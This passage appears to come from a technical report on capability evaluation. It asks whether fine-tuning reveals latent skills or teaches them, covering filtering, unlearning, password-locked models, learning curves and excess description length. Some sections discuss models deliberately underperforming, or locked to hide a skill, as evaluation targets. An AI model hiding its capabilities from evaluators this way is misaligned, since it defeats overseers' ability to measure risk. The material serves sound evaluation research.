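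However, a model that lacks the knowledge can gain points without acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents that contained false biology, expecting this to make them worse, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. Such clues were easy to find in the original multiple-choice test, where always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers removed many of the questions that a model could answer from the choices alone, but some shortcuts apparently remained.

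### How much training does a missing skill need?

Later studies reached very different results. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia without the biology articles, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) did something similar with medical web pages. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences instead of language. In all three, the target was to predict the missing kind of text or sequence as well as a model trained on unfiltered data does.

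| Study | Missing material | Size of model | Later training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dual-use biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Hundreds of millions of tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 113 million to 1 billion | 0.10 to 0.13 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

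Glarou and Jaggi's figure of a hundred thousand tokens, roughly the length of a novel, is about 3,000 times smaller than the one from O'Brien and colleagues. The gap is probably due in part to what each study measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, because most of the words require no medical knowledge, but answering a question about a particular virus requires the fact itself. The filters also left different amounts of related material in the training data, and the models could learn part of what they were missing from it.

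Glarou and Jaggi also show that a model's history can make a missing skill harder to teach. While training some models on the filtered data, they repeatedly took small steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, these models needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, twenty times as many as models trained with filtering alone. Neither kind of model had learned medicine in the normal way, so an evaluator who used the amount of training to measure how much skill was missing would be misled by the twentyfold difference.

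Once a model has caught up, its training history may be hard to detect. Maiwald and colleagues gave their retrained protein model and an unfiltered one the same further training in predicting the effects of mutations. The two models performed similarly throughout and ended up almost equally accurate, on viral proteins as well as others.

### Do the two ranges overlap?

A fair comparison needs the same kind of model, the same skill and the same target score, so that only the model's training history differs. Several studies come close by comparing filtered models, whose training data had material on the skill removed, with unlearned models, which learn the skill normally and then get further training meant to remove it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) made this comparison for medicine in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models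 needed 1.5 times as much data as the unlearned model when the filter had removed whole documents, and 13 times as much when it had removed individual words and phrases.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In the main experiment, models learned chess from game records, and the skill was responding legally to check. Some models never received a training signal for these moves. Others learned them, and then the researchers removed the skill or stopped training it. Marosi and Antal then added the missing signal and measured how much data each model needed. They repeated the comparison with text strings that describe molecules, where the skill was closing a ring of atoms correctly, and with ordinary web text, where it was matching verbs to their subjects.

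| Study | Skill | Data needed by models that never learned it, relative to models that once had it |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dual-use biology | More than 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | About 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.5 to 13 times |
| Marosi and Antal | Responding to check in chess | 5 to 20 times |
| Marosi and Antal | Closing rings in molecules | 4 to 11 times |
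| Marosi and Antal | Matching verbs to subjects | 0.8 to 2.7 times |

Teaching a missing skill usually takes several times as much data as restoring a suppressed one, and sometimes more than ten times as much. But the ranges overlap for grammar, where some models never directly trained in the skill caught up with less data than models that had once learned it. Models get so much practice with singulars and plurals from other English text that the direct training adds relatively little.

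The overlap is much worse if we compare raw amounts of data across studies. The unlearned model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, which had once known biology, needed 13 million tokens to recover. That is over a hundred times as many as the roughly 0.1 million needed by the filtered models that Glarou and Jaggi tested, which had seen far less medicine than normal. The two studies used different models, subjects and methods, but an evaluator's will differ from theirs too, so no single number of tokens separates elicited gains from taught ones.

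Password-locked models seem to be among the easiest to restore, since one demonstration can unlock them. However, nobody appears to have run the same test on locked, unlearned and filtered versions of the same large model, and training on a single demonstration for many rounds is hard to compare with training on millions of tokens once or twice.

Training on unrelated data separated the chess models more sharply. When training resumed on positions without check, models that had gone through one kind of unlearning regained a high level of skill within 12 steps, while models that had never learned the skill barely changed. This agrees with what O'Brien and colleagues found using Wikipedia articles, and recovery on unrelated data may be a better sign of a suppressed skill than how quickly a model improves with direct training.

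This sign is imperfect, though. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, and its predictions for viral proteins improved too. The improvement equaled 63% of the gap that filtering had created, although an unfiltered model given the same training still did better. Here the unrelated data taught the model something about mutations in general, which it could apply to viruses.

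### Never taught is not the same as absent

The chess experiments also cast doubt on whether the models without direct training lacked the skill. Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games in which no check ever occurred, then showed them positions from other games in which a king was in check for the first time. Among the legal replies, these models gave the top rank to the player's move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with normal training. Training without checks had still taught the models most of what makes a good move. They mainly lacked the rule that a player must deal with a check, and they often preferred moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check.

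To see how much this background helped, the researchers invented a scrambled rule as a control, using a fixed code to replace each correct reply to a check with another label. The scrambled rule was as regular as the real one but unrelated to the rest of chess. Models starting from scratch learned both rules equally fast, but models that had already learned the rest of chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. So earlier training may partly prepare a model for a skill it has never practised, and fine-tuning then only has to complete that skill.

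This affects the comparison because the models that "never had the skill" may have been closer to having it than that label suggests, and a truly unprepared model might need far more data. With all the check positions restored, the best-prepared chess models needed less than 1% of the data required to learn the skill from scratch, or 3% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up on other positions.

The head start also grew as training went on. Marosi and Antal withheld the capitals of countries from a seven-billion-parameter model, then restored them at several points in its training. From the last three points, the model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% as much data as it would have needed to learn the capitals from scratch. It still had to learn the capitals themselves in each case.

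### How far do ordinary models resemble these?

Artificial locks may be easier to undo than natural underperformance. A password-locked model can learn one simple rule, such as "imitate the weak model unless the password appears", and fine-tuning only has to break that rule. The fine-tuning that created the lock also trained the model to do the task well when it saw the password, so the skill was probably easy to elicit. In an ordinary model, a skill might depend on many habits, with no single rule to break and no recent training on the task. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that such cases may need many more examples, and Taylor and colleagues have similar doubts about models that underperform for reasons of their own. Although one demonstration is often enough to unlock a password-locked model, a gain that requires fifty was not necessarily taught.

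Filtering has a different weakness as a model of missing skills, which is that it works best on facts, because a fact may appear only in documents that a filter can recognise. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dual-use biology well when the prompt included the relevant passage. The models could still read and reason about biology, and lacked only the information. Knowing one such fact also gives a model little information about another, so facts are useful for tests that keep some of them out of the training data.

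Writing in a particular programming language, such as Rust, is closer to what most capability evaluations measure. Marosi and Antal filtered the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model to leave only 3% of the usual amount of Rust code. When they asked the model to write short Rust functions, 18% of its attempts compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After further training on unfiltered data, equal to 13% of its original training, 37% compiled. That is far more training than an evaluator's fine-tuning run, but only a small part of it was Rust. On a simpler measure, predicting words specific to Rust, the model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

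The laboratory troubleshooting in the earlier example would be even harder to filter out. A developer could remove every document about a dangerous pathogen, but texts on ordinary biology, chemistry and even cooking would still contain the habit of checking the controls before blaming the reagents. A model trained without the dangerous documents would probably lack some facts but have most of the reasoning, and fine-tuning on 500 solved problems could supply the facts and bring out the reasoning at the same time.

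It is also unclear how these results apply to larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training to catch up, and that the share fell even faster for unlearned models. Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens, but Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed more, because filtering had put them further behind. None of these models had more than seven billion parameters, so a data budget that separates hidden skills from missing ones in these experiments may not do so in the far larger models that developers now test.

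## Does rapid improvement from little training show that the skill was already there?

When a model's score rises a lot after training on a few examples, it is natural to conclude that the model already had the skill. The reasoning is that a small amount of training can't add much knowledge. Five solved problems contain only a few facts, and a change to a handful of weights stores only a few bytes. If that little information can't explain the improvement, the model must have used something it already had.

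*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case of the version about weights. They trained a Qwen model with about seven billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but adjusted only 13 numbers. Fixed random matrices converted those numbers into changes throughout the network. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as four or five English words. Although the model saw thousands of problems in training, it could store only 26 bytes about them, far too little to hold a course in arithmetic.

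This reasoning puts an upper limit on how much the training added, but the addition could still be important, because learning a short rule can raise a test score by many points.

### Drawing the learning curve

An evaluator can look for rapid improvement by fine-tuning fresh copies of the model on different numbers of examples and plotting the score against the number. A logarithmic horizontal axis makes the step from 5 examples to 50 as wide as the step from 50 to 500. On an ordinary axis, everything that happened in the first 20 examples would disappear into the left edge. In the invented laboratory case, fine-tuning on 500 solved problems raised the score from 30% to 70%. Two quite different curves could lie behind that result:

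| Training examples | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump and plateau | 30% | 52% | 66% | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| Slow climb | 30% | 30% | 32% | 41% | 56% | 70% |

When a model's score jumps after a few examples and then levels off, this is usually interpreted to mean that the early examples showed the model which of its abilities to use and later ones added little. A slow climb suggests that the model was learning more of a missing skill from each new example.

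Learning the answer format can also cause an early jump. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model learns the format quickly because the format is simple, while a new skill takes more data. A curve that jumps and then keeps climbing may therefore show a model learning the format first and the skill afterwards. To reduce this effect, the evaluator can explain the format in the prompt before any training, or grade only the part of the output that contains the answer.

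One run at each point is not enough, since a great deal depends on which five examples the model happens to get. The evaluator should repeat each run with different examples and random seeds and show the spread. Even then, it may be hard to say where the rise occurs. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) fitted hundreds of learning curves for probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal signals, with this formula:

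A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the score after n examples, L is the floor, U is the ceiling, k sets how steep the rise is, and m is the number of examples that produces half the gain. For 143 of the 424 curves that rose at all, m was uncertain by more than a factor of ten. The uncertainty was greater for curves that were still rising at the largest sample size, because a high ceiling reached late fits an unfinished curve about as well as a lower ceiling reached soon. Fine-tuning a whole model takes more compute than training a probe, so an evaluator will usually have fewer runs and probably more uncertainty.

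An S-shaped curve is not by itself evidence of elicitation. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed models for 12 hours as they learned from working on 134 tasks requiring different kinds of knowledge. Their average progress fit an S-curve very closely on a logarithmic time axis.

Teaching can also produce a jump, but it comes later. Donoway and colleagues compare the process to collecting a full set of coupons. Suppose a test depends on 50 facts that the model hasn't learned, each training example teaches one of them at random, and each problem requires five. After 50 examples, training has covered about 64% of the facts, but the model can solve only about 10% of the problems. After 150 examples, training has covered about 95% of the facts, and the model can solve about 78% of the problems. This would look like a jump on the plot, even though training taught every fact. The timing of a jump is therefore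 a better clue than its steepness to whether the skill was already there.

### Training a handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters that can change instead of the number of training examples. The researchers trained a few randomly chosen parameters, froze the rest, and then increased the number they trained. Random selection helps because picking the most useful parameters would itself add information about the task.

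Their measure of success, the gap-recovery ratio, compares this limited training with full fine-tuning:

gap recovered = (score after limited training − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before)

Morris and colleagues evaluated a Qwen model on six mathematics tests. It averaged 40.3% before training, 53.2% after they trained 196 parameters, and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. The ratio of the 196-parameter gain to the full fine-tuning gain is (53.2 − 40.3) / (55.2 − 40.3) = 12.9 / 14.9, or 87%.

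*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across subjects, task formats, model families and model sizes, as well as for reasoning models and when models used more computation to answer.

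Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 400 bytes. The researchers' simplified explanation is that each trained parameter helps the model reach knowledge it already has. Their parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters or training method might need fewer.

The gap-recovery ratio is easy to over-interpret. It treats full fine-tuning as the ceiling, so recovering 95% of the gap means little if full fine-tuning missed much of the skill. It is also unstable when the gap is small. On GSM8K alone, training the 196 parameters recovered 114% of the gap because full fine-tuning did slightly worse.

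The starting score matters as well. Before training, the Qwen model scored 76% on GSM8K in one of Morris and colleagues' experiments but 88.2% in figures they took from another group. Much of the rise from 76% to 91% may therefore reflect how the test presented the problems. Training 196 parameters of a Qwen model of the same size, specialised in mathematics, recovered only 29% of the gap, compared with 70% for 392 parameters. The specialised model is unlikely to have known less mathematics, so the number of parameters that need training probably also depends on how far a model is from answering in the expected way.

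We need a comparison to tell from any of these numbers whether training elicited a skill or taught it. A hundred parameters is few only if learning a missing skill would take many more. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), which introduced this kind of experiment, trained networks from random weights, letting them change only along a limited number of random directions. Those networks had no skill to elicit, yet relatively few directions were often enough for them to learn. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the smallest number that works depends on the training algorithm, the learning rate and how closely the researchers require the result to match full training.

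The experiment therefore needs comparison tasks of similar length, format and difficulty on which the model is known to lack the skill. An evaluator could train the same numbers of randomly chosen parameters in a model that never saw the relevant biology and in one that learned it and then had it suppressed. In a related comparison, Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand reduced the information it needed from later training, measured in bits, by a factor of about 10 to 100.

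### How short a program is enough?

Examples, prompts and parameters are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them all on one scale. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model's weights:

C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) for which the score of P with access to θ is at least δ

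T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights and P is the program. The program may contain a prompt, a few training examples or an adapter (a small set of extra weights). The researchers compress any text in the program using the model's own predictions, so text the model already predicts well adds little to the program's length.

On GSM8K, the three pretrained models tested initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. When a smaller model had random weights, no program tested scored above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. The random-weight model is a crude stand-in for a model that lacks the skill, because it can't read the questions either. The comparison shows that pretraining supplied something essential, which might have been mathematics, English or both.

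A model can need little information to show most of a skill but far more to gain the last few points. A single verdict on whether the whole gain was elicited or taught would hide this difference. The pretrained model SmolLM3, for example, stopped improving on GSM8K only when programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After its developers post-trained it, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes raised its score little further, although the post-training data included the GSM8K training problems.

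Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that nobody can compute the shortest program, so the lengths they report are upper bounds. Finding a short program that works proves that little information was enough, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the skill is missing.

### New rules can be quick to learn

Quick learning does not prove that the model already had the skill, since some new skills are easy to learn. Suppose an evaluator invents a rule that every answer must name the step after the faulty one. The model can't have known this rule, but two or three examples would probably teach it, because the model can already count steps.

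Donoway and colleagues describe the general case, in which a learner is choosing between m equally likely rules and one example rules out all but one of them. The learner's uncertainty then falls by log₂ m bits, or 3 bits if there were eight rules, even if the answer in the example was only a yes or a no. The example is this informative only because the learner could already represent the right rule. Whether that counts as having the skill is the same question that arose for models that know the parts of a skill but have never combined them.

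Learning a single new fact can also raise a score substantially. If 80 of the 200 laboratory problems depended on the same fact about an enzyme, one example that stated it could raise the score by up to 40 percentage points. In the tic-tac-toe test, a single winning game supplied everything a model needed. Before treating a jump in score as evidence of latent capability, an evaluator should check how much of the test depends on the same few facts or tricks.

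### Old skills can be slow to appear

Slow improvement doesn't prove that a skill was missing, either. The password-locked models that needed hundreds of multiple-choice answers already had the skill, but they needed that many because a single-letter answer carries little information. Poor labels can also slow improvement. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studied how to bring out knowledge that pretrained models already had, and found that accuracy depended on the number of labels in some conditions and on their quality in others. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points for the same labelling budget, so some of the apparent shortage of data was a failure to use what the model already knew.

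How much a model improves from a small update can depend on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained 120 parameters, the Qwen model reached 95% on GSM8K with reinforcement learning but only 84% with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from demonstrations has to store irrelevant details of the wording, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

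The style of the demonstrations also has an effect. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared styles of solution to the same problems and found that models could learn the more effective ones with smaller adapters. In both cases, the amount of training changed although the model and the skill stayed the same.

A badly chosen learning rate can also flatten a curve. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) found that training a random subset of parameters worked surprisingly well, but with a larger learning rate than expected. An evaluator who used a standard rate might have concluded that there was little to elicit. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size of update and averaged over three seeds. An evaluator who does the same should choose the rate using problems outside the test set, because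 choosing it by test score would inflate the result.

A skill can also appear during training and then fade. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tracked models that match images with text. In one test, a model had to match photographs of birds with descriptions that left out the species name. In one run, the score on species outside the training set peaked around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then fell. The usual procedure would have selected the model from epoch 60, because that version was best at matching photographs with species names.

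Another run trained the model only on species names. Its score on descriptions of unfamiliar birds briefly rose above the original level of about 14%, but the gain had almost vanished by the selected checkpoint, so an evaluator who tested only that checkpoint would have missed it.

Onda and colleagues therefore record the gain at the peak separately from the loss after it. They use "acquisition" for any rise above the pretrained level, though some of that rise may come from knowledge that the training only made easier to use. Scoring every checkpoint creates many chances for a lucky result, so the evaluator should confirm a peak on new problems.

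### Choosing a data budget

Evaluators can base a data budget on how many examples an attacker could collect. Redwood Research argues that a red team, a group that tests a system by attacking it, should be more capable than the human adversaries it stands in for. By the same principle, the budget would include at least as many examples as those adversaries could collect. This budget suits a test of what someone could make the model do, but it may be large enough to teach the skill, so it can't show whether the model already had it.

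To test whether the skill was already there, the training budget should be too small to contain it. If the laboratory test draws on 150 separate facts and each worked solution states two, 20 solutions can supply at most 40 of them. This is only a rough guide because it ignores methods, and one method may help with every problem.

Evaluators can judge this better by calibrating on known cases. They apply the same training recipe to models with a hidden skill, such as Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, and to models that never learned it. Suppose that 20 examples recover 90% of the performance gap in the locked models but only 15% in the others, while 500 examples recover 95% and 80%. Training on 20 examples would then separate the two groups well, but training on 500 would hardly separate them. Evaluators could also report how often each number of examples led to the wrong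 conclusion.

Without such a comparison, any fixed cut-off is arbitrary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not set a program length and score that would count as superficial adaptation, because they see no principled way to choose them. They report the whole trade-off between the two instead. Developers whose rules require a yes-or-no answer still need a cut-off, but they can set it before the test and publish the full curve with the result, so others can see whether a slightly different budget would have reversed it.

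## Can the amount learned be counted in bits?

A data budget counts examples, but examples differ in how much they can teach. In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues introduced excess description length (EDL), which measures in bits how much generalizable information a model takes from its training data. They expect EDL to be small when fine-tuning elicits a skill and large when it teaches one.

### Loss as the length of a message

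EDL relies on a link between prediction and compression. Suppose two people hold identical copies of a model, and one wants to send the other the answers to a list of questions that both can see. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the sender can use a good code to send it in about −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with 1/1,000 takes about 10. Apart from the choice of units, −log₂ p is also the loss that training is meant to reduce.

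The sender encodes the first answer using the model's prediction. Both people then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. They repeat this for each remaining answer. If the training helped, later answers take fewer bits to send. At the end, the receiver has all the answers and can reproduce the trained model, although the sender never sent any weights.

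Part of the total cost has nothing to do with learning. If the answers depend partly on chance, even a perfect model has to pay for the chance part every time. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the final model would pay for the same number of new answers:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, n is the number of training examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on test questions. Further passes through the data add nothing to the sum, because the receiver already has the answers, but they can lower L_test.

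Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 bits on the first answer, then 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, and after that it stays at 0.2. The excess over the final loss is 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1, so EDL is 3 bits, whether training stops after 5 examples or 5,000. If a second model's loss falls linearly from 2.0 to 0.2 over 1,000 examples, the average excess is 0.9 bits, so EDL is about 900 bits. Both models improve by 1.8 bits per answer, but the second takes 300 times as much information from the data.

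On a plot of loss against examples, EDL is the area between the curve and its final level. An evaluator can compute it from an ordinary training log and a test score. Dividing the area by the total drop in loss roughly estimates how many examples the learning took. With a drop of 1.8, an area of 3 gives about 1.7 examples and an area of 900 gives 500.

The calculation builds on Voita and Titov (2020), who measured how easily a small classifier could read information from a model's internal signals by counting the bits needed to send the labels. Whitney and colleagues (2021) subtracted from that count the best loss that any model of the same type could reach, which is usually unknown in practice. Donoway and colleagues instead subtracted the loss the model actually reached, so that the measure works on small datasets.

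### Should EDL per example rise or fall?

Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL changes with dataset size. They claim that EDL per example falls steadily when training elicits a skill, because the model gets nearly everything it needs from the first few examples. When training teaches a skill, they expect EDL per example to rise before it falls.

The table illustrates the pattern with the two invented models. It gives each model's EDL per example, in bits, assuming the model trains on its data once and its loss on the next answer equals its test loss.

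| Training examples | 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Slow learner | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The slow learner's figure is tiny at first because ten examples barely improve its predictions on new questions. Its total loss on the ten training answers was about 20 bits, and the final model's loss on ten new ones would be nearly as high.

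The earlier comparison with collecting coupons gives the rise a more realistic cause. If a task depends on K facts and knowing the relevant one lowers the loss on a question by Δ bits, the average EDL per example after n examples is

(KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 50 facts worth 2 bits each, EDL per example rises from 0.09 bits after 5 examples to 0.53 after 50, and peaks at 0.60 after 90. It drops to 0.20 by 500 examples, because most examples by then repeat facts the model has already learned. Total EDL levels off at 100 bits, the combined value of the 50 facts.

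In Donoway and colleagues' formula, total EDL accelerates only up to K examples, when the model has seen about 63% of the facts, and then its growth slows. This doesn't quite support their description of the gains as accelerating until the model has seen nearly every fact, after about K ln K examples (196 in this case).

Using the initial rise to recognise teaching has a more serious problem. The formula describes any learning in which the loss decays exponentially, so a skill that takes only a little data to elicit could follow the same curve with a small K. If K were 2, EDL per example would peak at about 4 examples, and an evaluator whose smallest dataset had 10 examples would see only a fall. In general, if loss declines gradually over one pass through the data, EDL per example must start near zero and rise, because a model that has barely changed has absorbed little from the data.

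Where EDL per example peaks is more informative than whether it rises. Some password-locked models needed a few hundred multiple-choice answers to recover a skill they certainly had. Their EDL per example might well rise over the first hundred or so, and an evaluator who relied on the direction of the curve would wrongly conclude that the training had taught the skill.

### Keeping the format out of the count

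Learning the answer format can also make teaching look like elicitation. Suppose that unfamiliarity with the format adds 1 bit to a model's loss on each answer and takes 10 examples to overcome, while a missing skill adds another bit and takes 1,000 examples to learn. If both parts of the loss fall linearly, EDL per example is about 0.5 bits at 10 examples, 0.1 at 100 and 0.5 again at 1,000. An evaluator who tested datasets of 10 to 100 examples would see EDL per example fall steadily, even though the model had learned at most a tenth of the skill.

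Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens. Without the format's share, the figures would be 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, and the rise would be easy to see.

This matters most for long answers, where counting every token would mostly measure style. A worked solution to a laboratory problem might run to 300 tokens. If learning the writer's style saves a tenth of a bit on each token, that is 30 bits per solution, whereas identifying one faulty step out of eight takes at most 3 bits if all eight are equally likely.

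But scoring only the final answer can undercount what the model is taught. In the story of the two people, the receiver is given all the unscored text, and none of it is counted. If the model trains on a worked solution stating that an enzyme loses its activity after repeated thawing, it can learn that fact without adding any bits to the count. An evaluator can avoid this by training on questions with short answers and no explanations, or can report the count both with and without the explanations scored, so that readers can see how much the explanations might have supplied.

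### What happened in the experiments

Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a TinyStories model with 1 billion. The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, lists the tasks as arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Across model families and sizes, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching.

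One control randomly shuffled the labels among the questions, and EDL fell to nearly zero. On a multiple-choice test with four equally common answers, for example, each shuffled label takes 2 bits to send because nothing in the training data helps predict it, so 100 labels take 200 bits. The final model would also need 200 bits for 100 new labels, so EDL, the difference, is zero. The control shows that EDL doesn't merely reflect how long the model trained or how much its weights changed.

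Whether shuffled labels give an EDL of zero depends on the model's starting probabilities. Suppose a base model gives each of the four letters a probability of 1/8 and spreads the other half over words that can't be answers. Each label then takes 3 bits to encode at first. Training on shuffled labels would soon teach the model to answer with a letter, reducing this to 2 bits, and EDL would be above zero. This makes the control more useful, because the EDL from shuffled labels roughly estimates how much the model learned about the format and about how common each answer is. An evaluator could compare it with the EDL from the correct labels.

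In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. This cut the information the model later needed to learn the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Fine-tuning on that task had looked like teaching before, but now it looked like elicitation.

This is better evidence than a comparison of two different tasks, since an easy task might need few bits regardless of what the model knew. Here the target task stayed the same and only the model's earlier training changed. The model had already taken in much of the necessary information during that training, so the result doesn't show that it needed less information overall to learn multiplication. EDL measures what is left to learn from a given starting point, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

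Arithmetic is an unusually clean case, however, because a researcher can teach multiplication separately and check that the model has learned it. For laboratory troubleshooting, the preparation would probably be partial and spread over many topics, and a factor between 1 and 100 would be hard to classify.

### Bits per parameter

A third claimed difference concerns adapters, which evaluators often train instead of the whole model. The most common type is LoRA, which adds a compact correction to some of the network's weight matrices. An adapter can store only a limited amount of information, so Donoway and colleagues divide EDL by the number of trainable parameters and look for the point at which the adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. They put this point at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching.

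*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much adapters can store by training them on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. Full fine-tuning of the same small model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the estimate of about 3.6 in *How much can language models memorize?*.

The threshold for teaching is therefore plausible as a storage limit, since a model learning a complicated skill might run short of space at a third or a half of the maximum. The threshold for elicitation is 20 to 340 times below the measured capacity, so a lack of space can hardly explain it. Taken literally, the thresholds also imply that 1,000 bits of elicited gain would need at least 10,000 parameters, while 1,000 bits of taught gain would fit in fewer than 1,000. The low figure seems more likely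 to reflect how little information elicitation requires, since a model that needs only a few bits will reach its best score while its adapter is still almost empty. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to explain the thresholds or predict their values.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how much an adapter can store. Tan and colleagues compared adapters with nearly equal parameter counts on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Those attached to the layers that process each token separately stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while those attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored only 0.53. Attaching an adapter to different layers could therefore change whether a result falls above or below a threshold.

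The 13-parameter adapter trained by Morris and colleagues could store at most 208 bits, whereas EDL estimates how many bits were useful. The two measures can't be compared directly in this case because Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and EDL so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

EDL also leaves out whatever a model memorises without getting better at new questions. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit secrets in the training data, and supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in them. Such secrets would contribute almost nothing to EDL, because learning them doesn't help the model predict new ones. This is an advantage for an evaluator interested in general skill, but it means EDL doesn't count everything the training put into the weights.

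### Can one answer carry many bits?

Donoway and colleagues argue that one yes-or-no answer can remove log₂ m bits of uncertainty by singling out one of m rules, and that the mutual information between the answer and the rule can also reach log₂ m bits. The first claim is right in special cases, but the second is wrong.

Mutual information is the average amount that one thing tells us about another. If Y is the answer and h is the rule, it equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the rule:

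I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

The last term can't be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed H(Y), which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. So on average, the learner gets at most 1 bit of information about the rule from such an answer, no matter how many rules there are.

A single unlikely answer can still give the learner much more information. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and one of them gives "yes" to a question while the other seven give "no". A "yes" identifies the rule and provides 3 bits, but it occurs only one time in eight. A "no" removes one possibility and provides 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits. The code handles this correctly, because an answer with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to send.

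The paper's formal proposition about this case, which it calls hypothesis collapse, has a related problem. It makes two assumptions about the example:

- exactly one of the m rules gives the observed answer;
- the rules divide equally among the possible answers, so that with k possible answers, m/k rules give each one.

Both can hold only if m/k is 1, which means there are as many possible answers as rules. With eight rules and a yes-or-no answer, an equal division puts four rules on each side, so the example leaves four candidates instead of one. In the proposition, the example adds log₂ k bits to EDL and improves generalization by log₂ m bits, which suggests that the improvement could be larger than the increase in EDL. But when both assumptions hold, k equals m and the two amounts are the same.

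The paper then drops the second assumption and bounds what one example can add by the smaller of log₂ k and log₂ m. This bound holds on average but not for every example. For the unlikely "yes", the bound is 1 bit, but encoding the answer takes 3 bits. The learner then makes perfect predictions, so EDL is 3 bits.

These mistakes weaken the explanation of why one example should be enough, but they don't affect the definition of EDL or the measurements. Choosing among eight habits takes 3 bits on average, which yes-or-no answers can supply with three well-chosen questions but not with one. A long demonstration has hundreds of tokens and can easily carry 3 bits.

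### How the training recipe changes the count

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a feature, since some methods extract information from data more efficiently than others. But it is a drawback for an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do before training.

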